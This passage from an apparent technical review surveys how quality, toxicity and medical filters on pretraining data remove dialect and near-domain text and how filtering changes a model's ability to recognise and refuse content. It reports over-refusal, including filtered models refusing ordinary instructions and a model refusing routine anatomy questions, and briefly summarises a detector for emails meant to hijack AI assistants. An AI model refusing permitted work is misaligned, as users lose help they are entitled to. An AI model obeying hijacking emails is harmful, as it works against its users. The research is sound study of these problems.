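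Region mattered most for the language detectors. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages were in English but full of product, personal or place names that the detector misclassified as another language. Others were in two languages, often with the same content in both. Asian pages still scored lowest on all four detectors after the team adjusted for topic and length. The true loss is probably larger, because the team had already excluded pages that one of the detectors rated as less than 50% likely to be in English. A developer auditing a quality label should therefore also audit the language detector, because otherwise the audit will miss the pages the detector removed.

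### African American English in open corpora

Deas and colleagues studied African American English (AAE), which they call African American Language, in 12 open corpora. They used the same dialect model as Sap's and Dodge's teams did. The table gives most of their results. Four of these come from samples because the full corpora were too large.

| Corpus | Documents classified as AAE |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |
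| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

These corpora differ in both their sources and their filters, so most of the gaps can't be attributed to a quality label. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu make a better comparison, because FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that scored well for educational value. The share of documents classified as AAE is about 30 times lower in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb, so the filter must have kept these documents at roughly a thirtieth of the average rate.

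However, many of them may not have been AAE. Three native speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics judged 1,054 texts from the C4 data, most of them from the final corpus. The higher the probability of AAE the dialect model gave a text, the less often they found features of AAE in it. They found them in 45% of the texts given a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23% of those given at least 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. Weighting these results by the number of C4 documents at each probability level gives an overall share of 42% with features of AAE.

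The annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts with real features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those seemed to be machine-written, and the rest included posts by companies imitating the dialect in their marketing. If both figures hold for C4 as a whole, only about one in five of the documents classified as AAE with at least 50% confidence is AAE by a native speaker.

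About 12% of the AAE documents in C4 also shared a sequence of eight tokens with a hip-hop song, although ordinary phrases can match at that length. Lyrics are part of African American culture, but they don't represent how people usually ask a doctor or a chatbot a question. The annotators judged that 24.5% of the C4 texts reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% would be inappropriate for a model to produce. Both figures are weak evidence, because the annotators agreed about as often as they would by chance on stereotypes and only slightly more often on appropriateness.

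The share of AAE in a corpus is therefore a poor target by itself. A developer could raise it by adding lyrics and advertising, and the corpus would still contain very little of how people who speak the dialect normally write.

### How 16 filters scored the dialect

Deas and colleagues then ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on documents from RedPajama-v2. They compared texts that the dialect model rated at least 80% likely to be AAE with an equal number that it rated at least 80% likely to be white-aligned English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAE texts lower scores on average. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as their example of good text.

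This result is less convincing than it sounds. In the C4 documents, the annotators found features of AAE in only about 30% of the texts the model rated at least 80% likely to be AAE. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the supposed AAE in the comparison was something else, such as the keyword lists that a quality filter ought to remove. The AAE texts were also about a third shorter on average, and Gururangan's and Lucy's teams both found that shorter texts tend to score lower. Average scores also don't show how many documents in each group would fall below a developer's threshold.

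A second test used texts of known origin: tweets, hip-hop lyrics and transcripts of spoken AAE. Eleven of the filters scored the transcripts higher than the tweets or lyrics. That is mildly reassuring about everyday speech, but such transcripts are rare online, so a web corpus would contain few for a filter to keep. The test also had no matching texts in white-aligned English, so it shows how the filters respond to different kinds of writing but not whether they disadvantage the dialect.

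The filters probably do remove AAE at a higher rate, since so many of them lean in that direction, but these results don't show how large the effect is on real AAE. A developer could measure this by scoring conversation transcripts in both dialects, matched for length and subject, and counting how many in each group fall below the planned threshold.

### Filtering images by their captions

Similar gaps appear in datasets for image models. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined DataComp, a collection of web images with captions. Developers filter it by keeping the 30% of image-caption pairs that match best according to CLIP, an OpenAI model. Captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. English captions passed more often than those in any other language, at 48%. Among about 11,000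 images that each contained one face, software counted 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. The software guesses gender from appearance and makes mistakes, and the gaps may partly reflect how different websites write captions. Images that CLIP associated with white faces passed less often than those it associated with Black or Latino faces, so not every result favoured the majority group.

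### The case for quality labels

Developers accept losses like these because quality labels improve models. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on text that a classifier had sorted by quality. Accuracy on standard tasks rose steadily with the rating and was 6% higher for the highest-rated text than for the lowest-rated. Models also did better when trained on filtered web text than on unfiltered text from the same source.

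Quality labels can also make training more efficient. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that German models did better when they read a small, strictly filtered set several times than when they read a larger, less filtered set once. This held for every model size and amount of training in the experiments, with no sign that the benefit of repetition was running out. This result weakens a common argument for mild filtering, that languages with less text online need to keep all of it.

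Developers should filter for quality only up to a point. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that quality filtering helps mainly by removing bad data at scale, and that small sets of excellent text are too uniform to train on alone. If that is right, a developer could get much of the benefit by removing obvious junk and keeping most amateur writing. Gururangan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Gao in which aggressive filtering with a GPT-3-style classifier made models worse at downstream tasks.

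The gains are real, but the usual benchmarks would miss most of the loss described in this section. Deas and colleagues point out that HellaSwag draws on video captions and MMLU on academic exams, so neither is likely to contain AAE. Even if a few test questions were in AAE, a sharp drop on them would barely change the overall score, just as a drop on biology questions can go unnoticed in MMLU's average.

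Some labels also select text similar to what the tests cover. FineWeb-Edu's label selects educational text, and MMLU consists of exam questions. A higher MMLU score is good evidence that the label helps with academic knowledge, but it doesn't measure whether the model has become worse at understanding a patient who writes informally.

### What is known about the trained model

The studies of school newspapers, personal websites, AAE and captioned images measured quality scores or what filters removed. None of them trained models with and without a filter to compare how well the models handle each group's writing, as Welbl's team did for a toxicity filter. A quality filter that removes most of a dialect would probably make a model worse at it, but the effect could be anywhere from trivial to serious. The next section covers tests of how quality filters affect a model's ability to recognize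 toxic text.

The closest evidence comes from a study that added text instead of removing it. In *BERnaT*, Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues (2025) trained three groups of Basque encoders, which are models that analyse text but don't generate it. The first group learned from 1.2 billion words of mostly standard Basque, including news and Wikipedia. The second learned from social media posts and from older books, mostly written before Basque had a standard form. The third learned from both collections. The team divided its tests into standard tasks, such as classifying news articles, and nonstandard ones, such as analysing tweets and dialect sentences.

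The models trained on both collections did better than the standard ones on nonstandard tasks and no worse on standard tasks. The benefit was larger when there were few examples for fine-tuning. This is evidence against the assumption that training on informal or dialectal writing makes a model worse. The comparison doesn't measure how much a quality filter hurts performance, because the models trained on both collections saw more text in total and the added text came from specially collected sources.

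A developer could adapt this design by training one model on text that passed the quality label and another on an equal amount of text with only obvious junk removed, then testing both on standard and nonstandard tasks. In the Basque experiments, smaller models did better when they specialized in either standard or diverse text, while larger ones did better with both. A developer who ran the comparison only on small models might therefore wrongly conclude that nonstandard text hurts performance on standard tasks, and remove writing that the full-sized model could have used.

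## Testing whether a filtered model can still recognize and refuse

Filtering can also change how well a model handles the target concept. A model trained on almost no abusive text may fail to recognize abuse, and one trained on nothing about dangerous pathogens may not learn which questions about them to refuse. Rathi and Radford cite Jeff Wu's 2021 essay *Filtering vs finetuning* for this concern. Intuitively, a developer should get better results by letting the model learn the dangerous material and then teaching it how to respond than by filtering the material out.

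A model with no hazardous knowledge may still try to answer questions that call for it unless it has learned to refuse. When Rathi and Radford asked how adults usually get botulism, one of their filtered models listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The user may also supply the missing knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they gave their filtered models relevant passages.

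### Three abilities to test separately

Classification is the ability to tell text that contains the target concept from text that doesn't. A developer can measure it by asking the model directly, by asking after fine-tuning the model on labelled examples, or by training a probe, which is a simple classifier that takes the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) as input. A probe can succeed where a direct question fails, because the activations can contain information that the model doesn't use in its answers.

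To test refusal, the developer gives a filtered and an unfiltered model the same refusal training, then counts refusals on new questions. The questions have to include harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

Finally, the model may need to distinguish harmful from harmless cases within the concept's subject. A nurse and a poisoner may both ask how much of a drug is dangerous, and a novel may contain the same insult as a threatening message. An over-inclusive label seems most likely to damage this ability, because the text the filter wrongly deletes includes many of the harmless cases the model would need for comparison.

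A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a result on one is weak evidence about the others. Most published experiments cover only one or two.

### What toxicity filters did to recognition

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the largest early experiment on this question. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on filtered and unfiltered versions of C4 (without its usual blocklist) and the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including books, web pages, research papers and code. Their toxicity filters removed documents that Perspective scored above a threshold.

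To test classification, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text, then measured its AUC on four test sets. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. Before fine-tuning, they also counted how often each model continued a prompt with text that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more. The table shows the average changes for C4 relative to the unfiltered model.

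| Filter | Data kept | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the least toxic text (below 0.06) | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Removes text above 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Removes text above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Removes text above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Removes text above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Removes text above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
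| C4's blocklist | 78.6% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

Every filter that removed toxic text made the model worse at identifying it, while the filter that instead removed the least toxic text made the model better. The losses were small until the threshold fell from 0.5 to 0.3. Fine-tuning each model on about 1.3 million labelled examples, counting repeats, didn't make up for the losses.

The strictest filter on C4 lowered scores by 5.2% on average, but the loss was larger on one kind of text. On the fourth round of DynaHate, a set of hateful and harmless statements designed to fool classifiers, AUC fell from 84.2% to 75.6%, which cut the model's margin above the chance level of 50% by a quarter. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, AUC fell only from 91.1% to 90.2%. Adversarial examples depend less on obvious words, so a model may need to read more real abuse in training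 to judge them. But on the Pile, a filter with the same threshold removed a similar share of the text and lowered the DynaHate score by only 2.8 points. Longpre and colleagues trained one model per filter, so chance may have enlarged the drop on C4.

A filtered model also trains on less text, which could explain some of the loss but is unlikely to be the main cause. In another set of experiments, Longpre's team trained models on the Pile with one source removed at a time. Removing all code and mathematics, 19% of the data, raised toxicity identification by 0.2%, whereas a toxicity filter that removed the same share lowered it by 1.6%. Removing books, only 7% of the data, lowered it by 1.3%. Books contain more profanity and sexual content than the other sources, so they may teach a model what such language looks like, including in harmless uses.

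The blocklist gives some indication of what over-inclusion adds. On C4, it deleted 21.4% of the data, with about the same effect on identification and generation as the classifier that deleted 14.2%. On the Pile, it deleted 29.3% and matched a classifier that deleted 19.3%. In both cases, the developer lost about 50% more text for nearly the same result, but losing the extra text doesn't seem to have damaged recognition much. Perspective both chose what to delete and scored the generated text, which may have biased this comparison in the classifier's favor.

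These thresholds aren't comparable between studies. Welbl's team set its filter at 0.2 and removed 15% of C4's documents, while Longpre's team set its filter at 0.3 and removed 39% of the data. The two teams started with different versions of C4 and may have scored long documents differently.

### What a quality filter did to recognition

Quality filters, by contrast, tended to improve toxicity identification. Longpre and colleagues scored text with a classifier that compares it to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of C4 left toxicity identification almost unchanged (−0.1%), removing 27% raised it by 1.2%, and removing 54% raised it by 1.8%. One caption in the paper's appendix describes this as a decrease, but the main text and the figures beneath the caption show an increase.

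The filtered models also generated 7% to 11% more toxic text. A plausible reason is that the filter favours books, which are well written but often explicit. One of the quality labels that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested also favoured toxic sentences. But this can't fully explain the increase, because filtering out the highest-quality text also increased toxic generation, by 9.7%.

The gains in identification are about as large as the noise on individual tests. Longpre's team report two sets of scores for a model trained on all of C4 that differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test set, although their averages over all four test sets are within 0.2 points of each other. The improvement is probably real, because scores rose steadily as the filter became stricter.

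A filtered model can do better on average and still judge some groups' writing less accurately. For example, if a quality filter removes most of the African American English in a corpus, the model might more often mistake friendly conversation in that dialect for abuse. The four test sets don't cover this. A developer could check by comparing how often the model flags harmless text in each dialect, as Sap's team did for classifiers.

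### What happened when researchers added abuse

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added offensive text to the training data instead of filtering it out. They combined C4 with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content, so that the posts made up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so any change came from the added posts. They trained two models of about a billion parameters on each mixture, using different random starting points.

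They expected more abuse in the data to give the model a cleaner internal representation of it. A network often represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. It has to represent more concepts than this space has dimensions, so some directions overlap, and changing one concept then disturbs others. Li's team measured the overlap for concept *i* as its entanglement:

entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

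Here vᵢ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means the direction is independent of all the others, and 1 means it is identical or exactly opposite to another. If a network has N concepts in M dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)).

They first tested this in a tiny network that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions, where the lower limit on entanglement is √(8/44), or about 0.43. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, it was more entangled than the others. As they added more examples of that group, its entanglement fell sharply towards the average for the other patterns, about 0.8. This illustrates how rarity could make a concept harder to separate from others, but it doesn't show that the same happens with abuse in a language model.

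Li and colleagues tested the larger models more directly by asking them whether statements were toxic. Accuracy improved consistently as the share of 4chan posts in the training data rose. The team also trained a separate probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. Average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan posts than in the clean model. The 4chan-trained model also had more heads with especially high accuracy, which matter most for the methods described next. Heads in the same network aren't independent, so the published margin of error (0.67 to 1.18) is probably too narrow.

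### Whether abuse became easier to suppress

Before any correction, models trained on more 4chan posts generally generated more toxic text. Li's team then steered the models by shifting the activations of 30 selected attention heads away from the toxic direction during generation. At all three steering strengths tested, toxicity was lowest in the model trained on 10% 4chan posts. It was higher in models trained on more 4chan posts, but still lower than in the model trained on none.

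Stronger steering also damages ordinary writing, so the fairest comparison is between models with similar loss on general web text. The table pairs models this way and shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training data and steering | Loss | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, medium | 2.72 | 28.3 | 20.4 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 2.65 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
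| Clean, strong | 2.88 | 19.8 | 13.3 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 2.85 | 8.2 | 14.3 |

The model whose training data included 4chan did much better on ToxiGen prompts but no better on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence beginnings taken from web pages. The team had trained its probes on ToxiGen statements, so the steering may have been better suited to that test.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, gives stronger evidence. After DPO, the clean model scored 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts, barely down from 31.2. The model trained on 10% 4chan posts went from 46.1 to 13.0, and its loss was only 0.02 higher than the clean model's. Ordinary fine-tuning showed the same pattern much more weakly, with scores of 28.0 for the clean model and 25.8 for the 10% model. With either method, the lowest scores on both tests came at 10% or 15% 4chan posts.

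The best share of abusive text therefore depends on the goal. Recognition was still improving at 25%, while toxicity after correction was lowest at around 10% to 15%. Li and colleagues suggest that developers find the right share by experiment, since it probably changes with model and corpus size. They also tested automated attacks on the steered models with 200 prompts. The attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained with 10% 4chan posts and 46% of the time against the clean model, a difference that could be due to chance.

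Li's results are weaker evidence about filtering than they may seem. The smallest amount of 4chan tested was 5% of the corpus, whereas only about 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more on Perspective. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a developer deletes a fraction of a percent. 4chan posts are also short, informal and conversational, and C4 contains little writing of that kind, so some of the improvement might come from the style instead of the abuse. Adding an equal amount of harmless forum posts to another model's training data would show how much. If those posts helped too, losing harmless informal writing mislabeled as toxic would account for more of the cost of filtering than losing actual abuse.

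### What happened when researchers removed medicine

Rathi and Radford cite both studies and *Safety Pretraining* (Maini and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that models trained on less toxic text are harder to teach the right response to toxic requests. They got a different result in their own experiments on medicine.

The first test used probes trained to classify individual tokens as medical or non-medical. Models trained on filtered data did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model. The gap was larger for small models trained with token-level filtering, but it closed as the models grew. A model can therefore recognize medical content reasonably well even after a filter has removed most of it from the training data.

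The researchers ran the refusal test on 1.8-billion-parameter models that they had already trained to chat. They fine-tuned each model to give a one-sentence refusal to commonly searched health questions and to respond normally to general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, then had Claude Sonnet 4 identify refusals on new questions from both sets.

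The model trained with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse general instructions notably more often. The model trained with loss masking, which left the tokens visible as context, refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with medical documents removed refused general instructions almost as often as health questions, so it had not learned which to refuse.

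Deleting whole documents is the most over-inclusive of these methods, since only about half of the tokens in the deleted documents were medical. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse with a single token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused general instructions and lagged only slightly on health questions, so it could evidently tell the two kinds of question apart. The excess refusals therefore depended at least partly on how the developer taught the model to refuse, and the loss of harmless text may not fully explain them. A developer who sees excess refusals should try another refusal format before blaming the label.

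The filtered model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, so the unfiltered model can have refused at most half of them, even though it had been fine-tuned to refuse them. More thorough refusal training might have narrowed the gap between the two models.

A larger gap in the evidence concerns biology. Rathi and Radford removed medical questions from Alpaca, and most of the remaining instructions have little to do with medicine. A model would be much more likely to mistake a question about how enzymes work or why a dog limps for a medical question than to mistake a request for a poem for one. The experiment shows that token removal doesn't make a model refuse everything, but it doesn't show whether refusals spread to biology.

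Rathi and Radford did test distinctions within medicine, by training probes to tell neurology preprints from infectious disease preprints. Models trained with token-level filtering did much worse on this than the unfiltered and document-filtered models, although all of them were about equally good at telling either subject from non-medical text. Rathi and Radford conclude that a filtered model can't support different rules for different parts of the removed subject. But they ran this test only on models with 61 million parameters. The gap in recognizing medicine closed as models got larger, and this one might too.

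A developer might want a model to explain how vaccines work but refuse to help make a virus more dangerous. If a broad hazard label removes both subjects from the training data, the model may recognize both as unfamiliar biology but be unable to tell which one it should refuse to help with.

### Why abuse and medicine may differ

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on precise knowledge than on general tendencies. This could explain the difference, since medicine is mostly facts and abuse is a way of treating people. Their hypothesis only covers what a filter can suppress. A natural way to extend it to recognition is to suppose that a model needs only a rough idea of a subject to identify it, but needs judgement built up from many examples to identify abuse.

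On this view, broadening a label for factual knowledge would deprive the model of knowledge about closely related topics but leave its ability to recognize the subject mostly intact. Broadening a toxicity label would remove examples the model needed to recognize insults, and would do little more to prevent abusive output, because the model could still assemble an insult from ordinary words.

Longpre's results support only part of this. The strictest filter cut toxic generation by half, so filtering can suppress a general tendency considerably. But blocking a tendency completely does seem hard, since even with that filter the model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 55% of toxic prompts, compared with 84.6% without it.

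Rathi and Radford offer a different explanation, based on which tokens appear in the training data. Medicine has its own vocabulary, so after filtering, a word like "thrombus" is almost new to the model, and refusal training only has to teach the model to refuse when the input contains unfamiliar tokens. Abuse has much less specialized vocabulary, and most of the words in an insult are common in harmless text, so the model can't recognize abuse by unfamiliar tokens.

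If this is right, the model's refusals will follow the label instead of the developer's definition of the hazard. Suppose a developer wants to remove weapons knowledge but uses a token-level label that also covers most of virology. Virology would then become unfamiliar to the model, and refusal training on weapons questions could spread to questions about influenza vaccines. The model might even do better on a simple test of weapons questions and general instructions, because the removed material would be larger and easier to distinguish from everything else. An equally broad toxicity label would have less of this effect, because the words in most insults would remain familiar.

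The comparison between replacing tokens and masking their loss favours this explanation. Both methods left the models with far fewer correct answers to medical questions than the unfiltered model, but only the model trained with the tokens replaced, which had never seen them, refused more. If having no answer to give were enough to make refusals easier to learn, both models should have refused more. The document filter's weak result may also fit this explanation, because many medical words remained in documents that were only partly medical.

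Unfamiliar tokens aren't necessary for recognizing medicine, though, because the unfiltered model had seen all of the medical text and its probes were still slightly better than the filtered models'. Unfamiliarity may therefore help a model learn when to refuse without improving its underlying ability to classify. The results on neurology and infectious disease don't settle the matter either, because a model that has never seen the words for either subject also lacks the facts that distinguish them.

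### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A developer could test whether unseen tokens caused the extra refusals by adding medical terms to the corpus with placeholders, in spelling lists, alphabetical indexes and randomly ordered word sequences. The model would then train on the tokens but learn very little about disease or treatment. The refusal rate should fall to about the level of the model trained with loss masking if unseen tokens were the cause, and stay high if the cause was missing knowledge.

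To compare the two explanations directly, a researcher would need targets that differ in only one respect at a time. Medicine and abuse differ in two, since medicine is factual and has a special vocabulary, while much abuse is a tendency expressed in ordinary words. The table lists four harmless or familiar targets and what each explanation predicts about recognition after filtering.

| Target | If facts versus tendencies matters | If seen versus unseen tokens matters |
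|---|---|---|
| Medicine: facts in special vocabulary | Mostly survives | Mostly survives |
| Family card games: facts in everyday words | Mostly survives | Suffers |
| Insults that rely on slurs: a tendency with special vocabulary | Suffers | Mostly survives |
| Polite contempt: a tendency in everyday words | Suffers | Suffers |

The card games and the slurs are the useful cases because the explanations predict different results for them. The filters would need similar precision and recall on all four targets and would need to remove a similar share of the corpus. Otherwise, differences between the filters could be mistaken for differences between the targets. Labelling polite contempt accurately would be the hardest part.

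If unfamiliar tokens make refusal easier to learn, using a toxicity label to remove every slur from the training data could produce a model that reliably refuses prompts containing slurs. It would probably also refuse prompts that only quote one, and a test that measures refusals only on abusive prompts would miss this problem.

### Measuring what the excess text contributes

Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one measures the effect of removing all the labeled text, including the text that should have been removed. Isolating the effect of over-inclusion requires a third model, trained on a corpus filtered with a narrower label that removes mainly the target concept. All three models should have the same refusal training. The refusal rates below are invented.

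| Questions | No filter | Narrow label | Broad label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target concept | 80% | 86% | 90% |
| Near domain, harmless | 10% | 13% | 55% |
| Distant subjects | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The broad label raises correct refusals by four percentage points, but it also raises refusals of harmless near-domain questions by 42 points. A developer who tested only the target concept and distant subjects would miss the second effect and choose the broad label. If training a third large model costs too much, the developer can run the comparison on smaller models of several sizes.

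Paired questions can test whether a model distinguishes harmful from harmless questions within the subject. The two questions in each pair use nearly the same technical words, but only one is harmful. The model gets a point only if it refuses the harmful question and answers the harmless one. A model that refuses everything scores zero. One that refuses a share *r* of questions at random scores r(1 − r) on average, which is at most 25%. A score above that means the model can tell at least some of the cases apart.

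The developer should also record whether the answers are correct. A filtered model that confidently makes up an answer to the harmless question, as in the botulism example, has avoided an unnecessary refusal but hasn't helped the user. Counting refusals, correct answers and wrong answers separately shows whether the broad label has damaged the model's judgement or only its knowledge.

Testers should then give the model the same pairs with a relevant document attached. The document supplies the missing knowledge and also puts the removed vocabulary into prompts that the model has to handle normally, such as a student's request to summarize a virology chapter. The model may refuse that request if it learned to refuse unfamiliar words. It may also comply with both requests in a pair if it never learned to tell harmless biology from harmful biology.

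## Making the label narrower

A developer whose label removes too much harmless text can rewrite the definition, add near-domain text to the classifier's training set, run a second classifier on blocklist hits, or label tokens instead of documents. It makes sense to try these in order, since each step generally takes more effort than the one before.

### Rewriting the definition

The easiest step is to tell annotators what doesn't count. In their definition of medicine, Rathi and Radford included symptoms and treatments, medical devices, human physiology, virology, immunology and medical genetics. They excluded non-medical biochemistry and genetics, animal behaviour, epidemiology, psychiatry and casual mentions of body parts. They took most of these choices from the topics on three medical tests, so their definition, like one based on WMDP-Bio, reflects what tests cover, which may not be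 what a developer needs to remove.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) independently repeated much of this work and added separate categories for near-domain text. A language model assigned each document to one of five classes: medical, veterinary, molecular biology, organismal biology or other. Every prompt included both lists and an instruction to judge a document by its subject instead of its vocabulary. The model's labels had an F1 of 0.89 on 300 documents that the researchers labelled by hand. This F1 is a rough estimate, because their other figures imply that about a tenth of the corpus was medical, so a random sample of 300 would contain only about 30 medical documents.

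Neither team tested its annotator without the exclusions, so nobody knows how many false alarms the exclusions prevented. A developer could find out with little work by labelling 1,000 documents under both definitions and having experts read only those where the labels differ.

The most useful counterexamples are close to the label's boundary. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes three proteins that a biosecurity classifier wrongly flagged. One is from tick saliva and is used in research on preventing blood clots, one is an antimicrobial from a bacterium, and one is a *Staphylococcus aureus* protein that researchers use to study inflammation. All three have alarming origins and legitimate uses. Telling annotators that an origin in a pathogen isn't enough by itself to apply the label would help them with these cases, whereas excluding "general biology" wouldn't.

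Some definitions have more than two levels. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biology into three sets: a very narrow set of topics linked to catastrophe, biomedical research that could be misused, and a broad set of related, beneficial biology. It uses them to test whether chatbots refuse the right questions, but a training label could use the same division. The developer could then report how much of the removed text came from each set.

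A definition can be made too narrow. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing experiments that filtering whole fields of science or engineering can produce durable safeguards, but filtering niche scientific topics does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes filtering as more effective on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. A model may be able to work out a missing niche topic from the surrounding field, in which case an effective filter has to cause some near-domain loss. But the experiments behind these conclusions differed in much more than breadth. The conclusions also don't justify keeping plain errors, such as a biology filter that removes a basketball article. A developer who removes a topic from the definition should run paired training again and check that the model still lacks the hazardous knowledge.

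A good definition also has no effect if the classifier doesn't follow it. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model refused routine anatomy and pharmacology questions, although Anthropic says the model's biology and chemistry classifier targets dual-use content that could help malicious actors. The test couldn't show whether that classifier caused the refusals. A low threshold can also undo a careful definition. Glarou and Jaggi chose a cutoff with 99% recall to catch nearly all medical documents, but its precision was 45%, so more than half of the documents it removed were not medical by their own five-class definition.

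### Adding harmless near-domain text to the training set

A classifier learns from the contrast between its positive and negative examples. If the positives are papers on dangerous viruses and the negatives are recipes and sports reports, almost any biological term is enough to tell them apart. Adding harmless virology to the negatives makes those terms less useful, so the classifier has to rely on other differences. Machine learning researchers call such examples hard negatives.

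The clearest test comes from another field, detecting emails that try to hijack an AI assistant. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) compared a detector trained with harmless examples that resemble attacks and one trained without them. The detector trained with these lookalikes flagged none of 113 new harmless examples, while the other flagged six. It was also much better at finding attacks, with an F1 of 0.451 compared with 0.038. In a related test, the researchers tried to reduce false alarms by changing the threshold instead, but the detector then missed a substantial share of the attacks because attacks and harmless lookalikes had similar scores.

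Zero false positives out of 113 is still consistent with a true rate of about 3%, which would be far too high for a rare hazard in a large corpus. The new examples also came from the same collection as the training ones, so the detector may have learned the style of that collection. The result supports the general method, but the improvement probably won't be the same size for biology labels.

The text added as negatives should include difficult material. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which screen a chatbot's conversations for dangerous content, wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. A developer who added only school textbooks could easily miss this kind of error. Among classifiers equally resistant to attack, larger ones generally had fewer false alarms on both sets, so a larger classifier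 may also help, though it costs more to run.

A developer who has already paid experts to read flagged documents, as precision sampling requires, can add the false alarms they found to the classifier's training set as negatives at no extra cost. The developer then has to measure precision on a fresh sample, because the classifier was trained on documents from the old one. The experts also need to check the added documents carefully, because a hazardous paper among the negatives would train the classifier to miss similar papers.

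### Running a second classifier on blocklist hits

A blocklist can search a whole corpus with little compute, and a classifier can then check only the documents the blocklist flags. Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones. The blocklist flags 980 of these and 80,000 harmless ones. The classifier then confirms 95% of the flagged hazardous documents and 5% of the flagged harmless ones.

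| | Hazardous removed | Harmless removed | Precision | Hazardous missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 980 | 80,000 | 1.2% | 20 |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 931 | 4,000 | 19% | 69 |

The classifier processes only 8% of the corpus and saves 76,000 harmless documents from removal, but it more than triples the number of hazardous documents missed. It also can't recover any of the 20 hazardous documents that the blocklist missed. The developer should measure the classifier's 5% false-positive rate on blocklist hits, because those hits are harder to classify than random web pages.

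The second stage O'Brien and colleagues added had this kind of effect, but the one Chen's team tried made their filter less effective. A developer should therefore test the combined filter rather than assume that adding a second classifier will improve it.

The effect of the extra misses depends on how quickly a model learns from the documents that remain. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. Performance on Spanish recovered quickly when the filter missed even a small share of it. However, Spanish was such a large part of the data that missing 1% left about 7 million tokens, and the basics of a language may be easier to learn from leftover text than a laboratory protocol is. The experiment is a reason to check recall after adding a second stage, but a developer can't use it to predict the effect of 49 extra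 missed documents.

### Labelling tokens with features from another model

The first three steps still label whole documents, so filtering with even a perfectly accurate classifier would delete harmless paragraphs that share a document with the target concept. Rathi and Radford's token classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of their documents, but more than a tenth of the tokens were medical in only 37%. Many documents contain only a little medicine, and a document-level filter must either delete them whole or leave that medicine in.

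Labelling individual tokens by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford took their first labels from a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a language model's activations for each token, in which many concepts overlap, as a combination of features from a much larger set, with only a few active at a time. Many of these features respond to a recognizable subject, such as drug research. Rathi and Radford used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and labelled tokens in three steps:

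1. They had one Claude model describe each feature in words and another decide whether the description was medical. After dropping features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical ones.
2. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features were at least four standard deviations above their average activation.
3. They extended the label to any adjacent token with at least one active medical feature, and repeated this until no more tokens changed.

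Rathi and Radford required two features because a single one could respond to biochemistry or to health in general. The third step captures whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", instead of only the technical word. It can also spread the label into neighbouring biology, because it applies a much weaker test than the second step. They chose the cutoffs mostly by looking at examples and describe the labels as noisy.

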